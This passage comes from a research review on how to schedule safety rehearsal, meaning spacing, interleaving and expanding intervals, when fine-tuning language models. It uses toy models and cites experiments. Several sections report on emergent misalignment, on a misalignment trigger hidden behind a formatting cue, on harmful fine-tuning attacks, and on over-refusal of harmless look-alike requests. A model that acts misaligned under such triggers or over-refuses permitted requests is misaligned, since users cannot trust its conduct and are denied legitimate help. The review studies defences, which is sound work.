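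According to consolidation theory, a memory trace takes time to stabilize, and a second exposure is more effective once this process has advanced. *The right time to learn* (Smolen, Zhang and Byrne, 2016) describes an early version by Thomas Landauer, which multiplies two curves. One is the gain from a second exposure, which starts small because the effects of the two exposures overlap, and grows as the effect of the first wears off. The other is the chance that the second exposure can still reinforce the first, which falls over time. Their product peaks at an intermediate gap between exposures. Wayne Wickelgren later added that traces become more resistant to decay as they age.

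Experiments on nerve cells fit this account. In slices of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, repeated bursts of stimulation added up to stronger connections when they came 60 or 90 minutes apart, but not when they came 10 or 40 minutes apart. In cells from the sea slug *Aplysia*, five 5-minute doses of serotonin with 20-minute pauses strengthened a connection for more than a day, while the same total dose given continuously for 25 minutes did not do so reliably. Kornmeier and Sosic-Vasic point out that such strengthening has phases that fade over hours, days or months, and that the pattern of stimulation determines which phase a connection reaches. They caution that nobody knows whether this process directly produces the spacing effect in people.

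### A model with recency but no best gap

A small model helps show which of these ingredients are needed. A memory has strength m, between 0 and 1. Over a time t without exposure, m is multiplied by e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of loss. Each exposure adds η(1 − m), a fixed share η of the gap between m and 1. A repetition therefore adds less while the memory is still strong, as in deficient-processing theory.

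Gradient descent behaves this way in a simple model with one parameter θ, a safety loss of ½(θ − 1)² and a task loss of ½θ². A safety step with learning rate η adds η(1 − θ) to θ, and a series of small task steps shrinks θ exponentially towards zero. Here λ can be read as the amount of interference per task step.

Suppose the first exposure comes at time 0, the second at time s and the test at time T. The first exposure brings m from 0 to η, which shrinks to ηe^(−λs) by time s. The second exposure then raises it to

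ηe^(−λs) + η(1 − ηe^(−λs)) = η + η(1 − η)e^(−λs).

From there it shrinks for a further T − s, so the strength at the test is

m(T) = ηe^(−λ(T−s)) + η(1 − η)e^(−λT).

Only the first term depends on s, the time of the review, and it grows as s approaches T, so a later review always gives a higher strength at the test. For η = 0.5 and λT = 1, the strength is 0.28 if the review comes immediately, 0.40 if it comes halfway and 0.59 if it comes just before the test.

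This looks like a spacing effect, but it disappears in the psychologists' design. Call the retention interval R and hold it constant, so that T = R + s. The strength becomes

m = ηe^(−λR) + η(1 − η)e^(−λ(R+s)),

which falls as the gap grows. The second exposure is now equally recent in every condition, and a longer gap only gives the first one more time to fade.

| Gap, in units of 1/λ | Test at a fixed time after the first exposure (λT = 1) | Test at a fixed time after the second exposure (λR = 1) |
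|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The model includes only a recency effect. If both exposures could move, strength would be highest, at 0.75, with both right before the test, which is the argument for placing all rehearsal last. Adding more parameters does not by itself produce a spacing effect. Each parameter may have its own η (below 1) and λ, but if none affects the others, a longer gap between exposures at a fixed retention interval lowers every one of them, and therefore their sum.

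### What a best gap requires

The model can produce a best gap if decay slows after a well-timed review. For example, with λR still equal to 1, a review might halve the later rate of loss if it comes when the memory has partly faded, but not if it comes at once or very late. An immediate review still gives 0.28. A review after a gap of 0.5/λ brings the memory to 0.65, which then fades at half speed to 0.40. A review after 3/λ brings it to 0.51, which fades at full speed to 0.19, so the middle gap is now the best of the three.

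Psychologists have built this kind of rule into models of memory. Philip Pavlik and John Anderson proposed in 2005 that the decay rate of each exposure depends on how active the memory is when the exposure occurs. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) uses an alternative, in which each exposure gets just enough weight to bring the memory back to a preset level a short time later, so an exposure that comes while the memory is strong gets little weight.

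Models of the synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, suggest where such a rule might come from. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the strength of the connection. Learning pours liquid into it, and the liquid slowly spreads to the others. If uₖ is the level in beaker k relative to equilibrium, Cₖ the beaker's size and g the width of a tube, then

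Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁,ₖ(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ,ₖ₊₁(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ).

Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so levels change quickly in the first beakers and very slowly in the last. Liquid also flows back, so the slow beakers keep refilling the first one. As a result, the memory fades roughly as 1/√t, much more slowly than exponential decay.

Benna and Fusi simulated three strengthening events and always measured the synapse 100 time steps after the last one, so recency stayed constant. A gap of about 40 steps between events worked best. When the events were close together, a beaker could reach its limit and spill the surplus. When they were far apart, the liquid from one event had almost settled back to equilibrium before the next arrived, so little accumulated.

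Two beakers are enough to see how this works. Let the first drain into the second at rate 1, let the second leak at rate 0.1, and let each exposure fill half of the empty space in the first. Long after the last exposure, only the second beaker still holds anything. Compared with what a single exposure would have left there, two exposures with gap s leave

e^(−0.1s) + 1 − 0.5e^(−s).

This is 1.50 with no gap, 1.75 with a gap of 1.8 and 1.37 with a gap of 10. A gap gives the first beaker time to empty, so the second exposure can add more, while the slower beaker keeps most of what the first exposure put in. With only two beakers, the best gap is the same for all long retention intervals. With a row of beakers at many speeds, the best gap could grow with the retention interval, as it does in people.

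A parameter in an ordinary neural network is a single number with no slower store behind it, and nothing consolidates while training is paused. Momentum, the optimizer's running average of recent gradients, comes closest, but it is short-lived. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, calculate that a gradient's contribution to momentum falls to about 0.5% after 50 steps at a common setting. Networks could still show a spacing effect, because their parameters interact in ways that a one-parameter model leaves out, and the curvature of the loss changes as training moves through parameter space. But forgetting alone is not a reason to expect a best gap between repetitions, so experiments on networks would have to demonstrate one.

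### Evidence from artificial systems

The largest spacing effects come from systems that store text and look it up, without training any parameters. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They stored 100 facts three times each over a simulated month, along with 25,000 distracting entries from Wikipedia, and added more noise to entries as they aged. On day 30, the system retrieved 99.4% of the facts with the longest gaps, 38.2% with medium gaps, 29.2% with short gaps and 23.0% with massed repetition.

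The schedules rank in the same order as in people, but the newest copy of a fact was 14 days old in the long-gap condition and 30 days old in the massed condition. Noise increased with age, so the newest copy was also the cleanest. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated spacing from the principle that the "latest trace dominates under age-dependent corruption." Without noise, all four schedules scored near the maximum. Their experiment matches the middle column of the table above, where later is always better.

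*The Price of Meaning* (2026) repeats the comparison in several kinds of memory system and has the same problem. A database of embeddings retrieved 90.2% of facts with long gaps and 36.0% with massed repetition, but the massed copies were again all about 30 days old. A system that searched for keywords retrieved everything under every schedule. Another system relied on a model's context window, which is the text the model can attend to at once. Massed repetition scored 100% there and every spaced schedule scored zero, because the filler between repetitions pushed the facts out of the window. None of these results is evidence about what happens when repeated training changes a network's parameters.

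Chang and colleagues studied that case by resuming the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, and inserting passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In two conditions, the model was trained on each passage ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. In a third, it was trained on each passage only once. After each exposure, the probability of the correct words rose sharply, then fell as ordinary training continued. Forgetting followed a power law, so it was fast at first and then slowed.

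These sawtooth curves resemble the small model in two ways. Gains built up across exposures despite the losses in between, and the first exposure produced a larger gain than later ones did. Word-for-word repetition raised the probabilities more than paraphrases did, but those gains also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were about level. The experiment can't show which gap is best, because the gap was always 100 steps. Testing for a spacing effect would require comparing several gaps while keeping the last exposure at the same step.

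In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Right Time to Learn*, use "spacing" to mean the teacher's lead over the student in training. They trained the teacher a number of steps ahead, froze it, and then trained the student on the same batches. This improved the student's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, by up to 2.31 or 3.34 percentage points, depending on the kind of distillation. The method does not lengthen the gap before the student sees an example again, and the researchers measured accuracy on new images, not retention after further training.

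Their explanation could still matter for forgetting. They argue that a teacher that is ahead of the student guides it to a flatter region of the loss. By the curvature formula of Ung and colleagues, that should also reduce the damage from later training. But this benefit would come from a steadier teacher, so it would not show that networks gain from spaced repetition.

The best evidence for a spacing effect in trained networks is an experiment on image classification. In *Do Your Best and Get Enough Rest for Continual Learning*, Kang, Seifer and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a series of tasks, each with new classes of images. Normally, a network sees one version of each image, perhaps flipped or otherwise altered, per pass through the data. Kang and colleagues instead put several versions of the same image into one batch and made proportionally fewer passes. With three versions per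 batch, the network saw each image just as many times, but the interval between batches containing it was three times as long.

Accuracy rose and then fell as this interval grew, and the best setting was usually three or four times the normal interval. Networks trained at three times the normal interval also forgot a task most slowly after training on it ended. The researchers tested the new schedule without the additional loss function they also propose. On a sequence of tasks built from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the schedule raised average accuracy from 77.2% to 79.7% with one established replay method and from 76.1% to 78.8% with another.

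How recently the network saw each image can't explain the gain. When the interval is three times as long, the final pass through the data takes three times as many steps, so the average image last appears further from the end of training. If recency were all that mattered, the normal schedule should have performed better.

The schedule changed more than the gap between exposures, though. Putting several versions of an image in one batch changes the gradient, because the network has to fit what the versions have in common, and it leaves fewer distinct images in each batch. Earlier researchers had used such repeated versions to improve image classifiers without considering the gap. The repeated versions may explain the rise in accuracy, and too little variety within batches may explain the fall at longer intervals. In a sense, the method even increases massing, because it packs several exposures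 into a single step. A cleaner experiment would keep one version of each image per batch and change only the order of the batches.

Experiments on language models have so far mostly compared ways of changing the gap between replays during training. For example, *FOREVER* (2026) reports that growing gaps beat equal and shrinking ones with the same amount of replay. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) compares an adaptive schedule with random replay, but the adaptive schedule also changes which examples are replayed.

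These experiments all measured ordinary learning, not refusals. They leave open two versions of the spacing hypothesis for safety rehearsal, which need different evidence. In the weaker version, a model refuses more reliably at the end of a run if the safety examples are spread out than if they all come first. Recency alone makes this likely, because spreading the examples out leaves much less task training after the last one.

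The stronger version of the claim is that spacing makes refusals more durable, so that they survive more later training without rehearsal. In the one-parameter model, further task training shrinks the memory by the same factor under every schedule. If one schedule leaves refusals twice as strong as another at the end of the run, they stay twice as strong throughout later training. If spacing slowed forgetting, that ratio would grow.

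## Interleaving safety examples with task examples

When a learner practices two kinds of problem, A and B, a blocked order is AAAABBBB and an interleaved order is ABABABAB. Interleaving puts a gap between one A and the next, so it can produce the spacing effect. It also puts different kinds of problem next to each other, so the learner can compare them. Psychologists can separate these effects by letting people rest between As, which creates the gap without the Bs.

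A model cannot rest in this way. It has to train on something else between two safety examples, so every spaced schedule for safety rehearsal is also an interleaved one. An experimenter can still vary what fills the gap and how often safety and task examples alternate.

### When people learn better from alternation, and when from blocks

Interleaved practice is usually harder, but people often do better on later tests. *Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say, Ada and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Doug Rohrer and colleagues shuffled mathematics problems so that students did not solve two of the same kind in a row. These students scored higher than students who practiced in blocks, both one day and 30 days later. Shuffling made them work out which method each problem needed, which students don't have to do in a block of similar problems.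 Other researchers found a similar benefit for undergraduates solving physics problems.

Grouping related examples into blocks works better than interleaving for some material. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) summarizes research on how people learn categories, such as categories of lines that differ in length and angle. People learn better from blocks when a simple rule decides the category, such as "short lines are A", and better from interleaving when they have to weigh length and angle together.

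Blocked practice can also help people learn two conflicting rules and a cue for which one applies. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose trees to plant in two gardens. Only leaf density mattered in the north garden, and only branch density in the south. One group learned one garden at a time, while the other switched between them at random. The blocked group was more accurate on a final test that mixed the gardens and gave no feedback. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model*, describe a similar result for stories that unfolded one way in a café and another way in a bar. In both studies, the blocked group did better even though the test was interleaved and so more like the other group's practice.

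Safety behavior resembles the task with the two gardens, because a model has to refuse some requests and answer others, and the request itself is the cue for which to do. If models learned as people do, training on safety examples in blocks might work well.

### Why networks forget under blocks

Standard networks show the opposite pattern and learn better from interleaved training than from blocked training. Flesch and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the garden task that used blobs in place of trees. Only the blob's horizontal position mattered in one task, and only its vertical position mattered in the other. An extra input identified the task. The network was perfect on both tasks after interleaved training, but after blocked training it had forgotten the first task and applied the second task's rule to everything.

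The network's hidden units, which lie between its input and output, suggest why. About 20% of them responded to the relevant feature in one task and not to the irrelevant feature in the other after interleaved training, but none did after blocked training. Within a block, the network could get every answer right while ignoring the input that identified the task, so training did not reinforce the use of that input.

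When a training block contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything has as low a loss as one that refuses only harmful requests. Training penalizes refusing everything only when the block also contains harmless requests.

Flesch and colleagues added two mechanisms to the network to reproduce the human result. They made the task signal "sluggish", so that it partly carried over from earlier trials and became blurred when the tasks alternated quickly. They also added a second learning rule that strengthened connections between the task signal and the hidden units relevant to that task, which protected the first task while the network learned the second. With both mechanisms, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, the network benefited from blocks much as people did.

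Russin and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the difference between learning by changing parameters and learning in context, which uses only examples in the input. They gave networks 32 labeled examples from two categories. Networks that learned only by changing parameters did better when the examples were interleaved, whether or not a simple rule defined the categories. Networks with earlier practice at learning in context did better with blocks when there was a simple rule. But that earlier practice had also used blocks, so this advantage was partly built in.

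Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so the benefit people get from learning in blocks is a poor reason to group safety examples together. The results for standard neural networks favor interleaving safety examples with task examples, but they do not show how finely the two need to be mixed.

### How finely to alternate

Safety and task examples can share every batch, alternate in short blocks, or come in long separate phases. Their order within a batch makes no difference, because training averages their gradients before updating the parameters.

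The one-parameter model used earlier for spacing, with a safety loss of ½(θ − 1)² and a task loss of ½θ², shows what longer blocks do. If safety examples make up a share γ of every batch, the gradient is γ(θ − 1) + (1 − γ)θ = θ − γ, so θ settles at γ. Now let K₁ steps of pure safety training alternate with K₂ steps of pure task training, at a constant learning rate η. With a = (1 − η)^K₁ and b = (1 − η)^K₂, θ eventually rises to

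(1 − a)/(1 − ab)

at the end of each safety block, and falls to b times that value at the end of each task block. The table uses η = 0.01 and a replay fraction of 10% throughout.

| Schedule | θ after safety training | θ after task training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed in every batch | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 safety step, 9 task steps | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| 10 safety steps, 90 task steps | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 100 safety steps, 900 task steps | 0.63 | Below 0.001 |

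θ averages 0.10 over a cycle in every row. With short blocks it stays close to that average, but with long ones the model loses almost all of its safety behavior by the end of each task block. A real model has many parameters and can often keep both losses low at once, so it should swing less.

A more general calculation also suggests that very fine alternation is almost the same as mixing. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two kinds of data, and H_A and H_B their curvatures. If a model trains for K steps on each, swapping the order of the two blocks changes where it ends up by about

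(Kη)² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The movement grows with the block length K, but the effect of order grows with K². Blocks ten times as long therefore make the effect of order a hundred times as large, provided they are still short enough for the approximation to hold. This is only a rough guide, because optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradients.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, compared long phases with finer alternation for training a model on both supervised examples and preference pairs. They proved that for some datasets, training on one kind of data and then the other leaves a gap between the model and the best compromise, however long each phase lasts. If the kind of data is instead chosen at random at each step, the gap shrinks towards zero as training continues.

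They also tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A judge model compared Llama's answers with reference answers from a preference dataset, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons Llama won.

| Method | Mostly supervised training | Equal shares | Mostly preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase after the other | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Both at every step | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
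| Random choice at each step | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Whichever loss lags further behind | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

Training in separate phases did much worse than the other three methods, which performed fairly similarly. All four methods scored between 72% and 76% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a smaller model, the last method swung widely between the two objectives when the program compared both losses only every 1,000 steps, much as the one-parameter model does with long blocks.

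These experiments measured preferred answers and general knowledge, not refusals. Computing both losses at every step made training over 50% slower, which is why Fernando and colleagues recommend alternating. Ordinary safety rehearsal avoids this slowdown because refusals and task examples use the same supervised loss and can share a batch.

### Lisa: alternating between two states

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied alternation directly to safety behavior in a method called *Lisa*. They designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 customer examples. Most of these examples were sentences to label as positive or negative, and by default 10% of the examples were harmful.

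Training alternates between two states. Let f be the loss on safety data, h the loss on the customer's data and w the parameters. One cycle works like this:

1. Starting from wₜ, the program takes K₁ steps on safety data to reduce f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖².
2. From the resulting parameters, w̃ₜ₊₁, it takes K₂ steps on the customer's data to reduce h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖².
3. The result, wₜ₊₁, is the starting point for the next cycle.

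The added term in each loss is the proximal term. Its gradient, ρ(w − wₜ) in the safety state, pulls the parameters back towards the point where the program last switched states, and the pull grows with distance. Huang and colleagues introduced it because alternation alone (ρ = 0) worked poorly with few safety steps. They measured drift, their term for how far the parameters moved between switches, and found it was smallest when safety training took up most of each cycle. They suspected that too much drift lets each state fit its own data and undo the other's training.

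The table shows what happened as they moved training steps from safety to the customer's task. Their "harmful score" is the attack success rate, in percent.

| Safety steps / task steps | Harmful score, alternation alone | Harmful score, Lisa | Task accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 / 0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.6 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 94.5 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.4 |
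| 300 / 700 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 94.7 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.1 |
| 0 / 1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.0 |

With alternation alone, fewer safety steps meant a higher harmful score. But the cycle always lasted 1,000 steps, so the amount of safety training changed along with its timing. Equal shares may have beaten 100/900 only because the model got five times as much safety training. To isolate timing, Huang and colleagues would have had to keep the shares fixed and vary the cycle length, for example by comparing 100/900 with 10/90.

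Lisa's bottom row suggests another explanation for its success. With no safety steps, the proximal term still kept the harmful score at 32.0, though task accuracy fell to 86.0%. Across five versions of the data, with 0% to 30% harmful examples, alternation alone lowered the average harmful score only from 48.3 to 46.1. The proximal term alone lowered it to 32.5, and the two together lowered it to 39.6. Most of Lisa's protection therefore came from limiting how far the parameters moved. Adding safety steps to the proximal term raised the harmful score but greatly improved task accuracy.

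Huang and colleagues also compared alternation with ordinary mixing, using what they describe as equal computation. Neither was consistently better. Mixing had the lower average harmful score on the sentence-labeling task (43.3 against 46.1), but alternation had the lower average across three models trained on school mathematics (46.5 against 48.1). The comparison was uneven because the mixed runs drew on 1,000 safety examples and the alternating runs on 10,000.

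Most of these runs included harmful examples that contradicted the refusals. With clean sentence-labeling data, the harmful score was 34.6 without any defense, 34.3 with alternation and 33.8 with mixing, all close to the model's starting score. Because the clean data did almost no damage, that experiment could not show which way of interleaving best protects refusals during harmless fine-tuning.

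### Interleaving against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior after narrow training. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment with open-ended questions that don't ask for anything harmful, so it is a different failure from complying with harmful requests.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on insecure code or on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. They spread ordinary, harmless requests and answers evenly through the training data. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to open questions. The table averages the results over the four datasets, with one run each.

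| Harmless data added | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 12.1% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 26.4% |

Adding 5% more data took about 5% more training compute and removed almost nine-tenths of the misaligned answers. Larger additions helped a little more, but they took more compute and made answers less coherent. Choosing better examples avoided much of this problem. When Kaczér and colleagues picked examples to which misaligned models assigned low probability, adding 5% reduced misaligned answers to 1.0%, with 13.4% of answers incoherent. They had to exclude refusals because these made more of the answers to general questions incoherent.

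In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment. Adding the original model's answers to questions about itself reduced the misalignment more than adding ordinary harmless data. The added data made up between 1% and 33% of the mix, and the highest fraction meant 50% more training examples. The method worked less well when they trained the model on insecure code instead. Like Kaczér and colleagues, they compared amounts and kinds of added data, not different schedules for the same data.

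A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble the narrow training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, 25.0% were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

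This is what we would expect from the garden experiment, in which interleaving taught Flesch and colleagues' network to use the cue that separated its two tasks. GPT-4o may likewise have learned to separate code from conversation, even though its trainers wanted it to behave well in both. Interleaving can teach a model to tell two kinds of example apart, but it does not ensure that the model uses the difference that matters for safety.

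General safety examples may fail when they do not cover the specific distinction the model needs to learn. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on research-related data made four models more misaligned in a privacy-sensitive setting. Mixing in 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the research examples four to one.

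### Harmful requests next to harmless look-alikes

These results suggest the more specific hypothesis that pairing each harmful request in the rehearsal data with a harmless look-alike should reduce over-refusal, because the model would learn to refuse one and answer the other. For instance, a request for help killing a neighbor might be paired with a request for help killing a computer program.

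A toy model with two numbers shows how this could work. Let u be how strongly the word "kill" pushes the language model towards refusing, and v how strongly harmful intent does. The harmful request scores u + v, and the look-alike scores u. The probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so both probabilities start at 50% when u and v are zero.

Training on the harmful request raises u and v equally, while training on the look-alike lowers u. If the first batch contains both requests, their effects on u cancel and only v rises, so the model begins to respond to intent rather than to the alarming word. With continued mixed training, the model might reach u = −3 and v = 6, and would then refuse the harmful request 95% of the time and the look-alike 5% of the time.

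Separate blocks give a worse result. Suppose a block of harmful requests raises u and v to 2. The model then refuses 98% of harmful requests, but also 88% of look-alikes. A block of look-alikes might then lower u to −2. The model now refuses only 12% of look-alikes, but also only half of harmful requests, because the second block had no examples of refusing them.

The hypothesis is that the data should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and that these should appear close to the harmful requests. The claim about content has stronger support than the claim about timing. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, shuffling refusals with three harmless tasks made over-refusal much worse in Mistral-7B. Code completion and German news look nothing like harmful requests, so those tasks gave the model little practice at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, however often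 they alternated with refusals.

The case for placing look-alikes immediately next to the harmful requests is weaker. A person who sees two requests together can compare them, but ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient for each example separately, and the contrast comes only from adding these gradients. Two requests a few steps apart should therefore have nearly the same effect as two in one batch, as long as the parameters change little in between. Putting both in the same prompt could be different, because the model could then use one while processing the other.

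The recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closest to a test with paired material. They trained GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Similar examples with one consistent difference taught the model to behave differently in the two cases. The experiment did not measure over-refusal or vary how close together the two kinds of recipe appeared in training.

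The experiments by Huang, Kaczér, Tagade and their colleagues also did not test adjacency itself. Testing it would require several runs with the same harmful requests and look-alikes, with the two placed in the same batch in some runs and hundreds of steps apart in others.

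## Expanding and adaptive review intervals

Flashcard programs rarely repeat a card at equal intervals. They show a new card again soon, then after a longer gap, and then after a longer one still. Several research groups have carried this pattern over to replay in neural networks, on the following argument:

1. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down.
2. Review helps most when forgetting is fastest.
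3. Rehearsal should therefore be frequent early in a run and rarer later.

In fine-tuning, "early" means soon after the new data begin, because a model that has already learned to refuse starts forgetting only then.

### The evidence in people

The first premise goes back to Ebbinghaus, who learned lists of syllables and measured how much faster he could relearn them later. Relearning took about 58% less time after 20 minutes, 34% less after a day and 21% less after a month. He forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, a pattern psychologists call the forgetting curve.

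The evidence for expanding gaps is more mixed. In 1978, Thomas Landauer and Robert Bjork repeatedly tested people on names they had just learned, with gaps between tests that grew, shrank or stayed equal. Growing gaps led to the best recall at the end of the session. In 2007, Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger compared expanding and equal schedules using word pairs. In the expanding schedule, people saw 1, then 5, then 9 other items before each test of a pair. In the equal schedule, they saw 5 each time. The expanding schedule led to better recall on a final test ten minutes later, but the equal one did better after two days. Karpicke and Roediger attributed the equal schedule's advantage to its first test, which came later and so took more effort. When they delayed the first test in both schedules, it hardly mattered whether the later gaps grew.

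Landauer and Bjork's reason for expanding gaps also differs from the second premise. The first test comes early, while the person can still recall the name, and each success allows a longer wait before the next. The aim is to test a memory shortly before the person would lose it, not while it is fading fastest. Supervised fine-tuning involves no recall, so it does not need an easy first test.

### What fast early forgetting implies

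Even if forgetting is fastest early on, the best time to rehearse depends on the goal. Suppose safety behavior starts at a full strength of 1, and task training multiplies it by 0.2 over the first half of a run and by 0.8 over the second half. The developer can run only one review, which closes half the gap to full strength, as with η = 0.5 in the earlier memory model of the spacing effect.

| Time of the review | Lowest strength during the run | Strength at the end |
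|---|---|---|
| Midway through the fast phase | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| End of the fast phase | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| End of the run | 0.16 | 0.58 |

Reviewing when forgetting is fastest keeps the lowest point during training highest, but it leaves the final model weakest because much of the forgetting happens after the review. Early review makes sense for a system that people use while it is learning. Developers usually release only the final model, so they should care more about the last column.

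Expanding gaps could still be best for the final model if each review slowed later forgetting. The argument for them therefore also assumes that rehearsal makes refusals more durable, which is the stronger version of the spacing hypothesis. If rehearsal doesn't do this, fast early forgetting is a reason to rehearse early only if the damage becomes hard to repair.

### The stability gap

Neural networks often lose old abilities fastest right after the data change. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image classifiers after every training step, whereas most researchers had tested them only at the end of each task. The classifiers were trained with replay, with part of each batch drawn from earlier tasks. At the end of one sequence of 20 tasks, accuracy averaged 32.9% across all tasks, but the lowest accuracy reached on each earlier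 task during training averaged only 0.5%.

De Lange and colleagues named this sharp drop and partial recovery the stability gap. The gap was larger when the new task was less like the old one. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits and then on rotated versions of the same images. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

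Their explanation is a problem for the second premise. As in the curvature approximation, the gradient of the replayed examples is close to zero when the new task begins, so the update comes almost entirely from the new task. Replay works largely by teaching the old task again after performance has dropped, not by preventing the drop. Replayed examples therefore have the least effect during the first few steps, when forgetting is fastest.

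More replay does not solve this. Researchers found in 2023 that the gap can occur even when a network continues to train on all its old data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) found the same in small networks that learn by trial and error to balance a pole. Each new task changed how the network received information about the pole's position and motion, but not the physics or the rewards. Every update used equal amounts of experience from each task so far. With all four learning algorithms, performance on an earlier task still dropped sharply after at least one switch, then partly or fully recovered.

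Pusch and colleagues also tested networks with parameters on a straight line between their values before and after learning a new task. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along that line, even though it had dropped during training. The drop therefore came from the path that training took, and the network could have avoided it and still reached the same endpoint.

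Introducing a new task gradually can reduce forgetting. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026), an image classifier learned five tasks with two classes each. The weight of the new examples rose gradually from zero instead of starting at its full value, and accuracy on old tasks dropped much less after each switch. This method slows learning of the new task as well as giving the old ones more weight at first, so the result does not show that early rehearsal alone would be enough.

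Patil and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions. They either started with the pretraining loss and gradually replaced it with the instruction loss, or mixed in a constant share of pretraining data throughout. Both methods reduced the harm that long pretraining otherwise did to later fine-tuning. The benefit of a constant share suggests that rehearsal does not have to be concentrated at the start.

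These experiments measured ordinary abilities. There is less evidence on refusals, and it is mixed. Most of the rise in harmful responses in Fang, Zhou and Chen's mathematics run came early, but Springer and colleagues' theory predicts a slow start followed by rapid failure. A temporary drop in refusals would also matter less than a lasting one, unless the developer stops the run and releases the model before refusals recover.

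### When emergent misalignment appears

Some safety failures appear only after the model has learned the new task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saving copies along the way, and also trained each model on secure code for comparison. The models then completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model rated the answers. A model counted as misaligned if its answers were significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code.

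Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment.

That is late relative to the task, but not always late in the run. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40, when the model had learned at least 93% of the task. In the other five runs, it came between steps 12 and 36. These points are approximate, since a small difference could exist for some time before it became statistically significant.

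Bad medical advice gave a different pattern. All 12 models became misaligned, at 38.6% progress on average. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because medical advice is closer to the subject of the test, which includes questions about harm and safety. A model that learns to give dangerous advice has already learned part of what counts as misalignment on the test.

In both cases, the training data contained bad behavior and the test did not measure refusals, so these results cannot be used to schedule rehearsal during fine-tuning on harmless data. But they show that no single forgetting curve fits every kind of safety failure. A developer who rehearsed mostly in the first few steps would have little rehearsal left to counter a failure that appears after the model has learned its task well.

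### FOREVER: measuring time by movement

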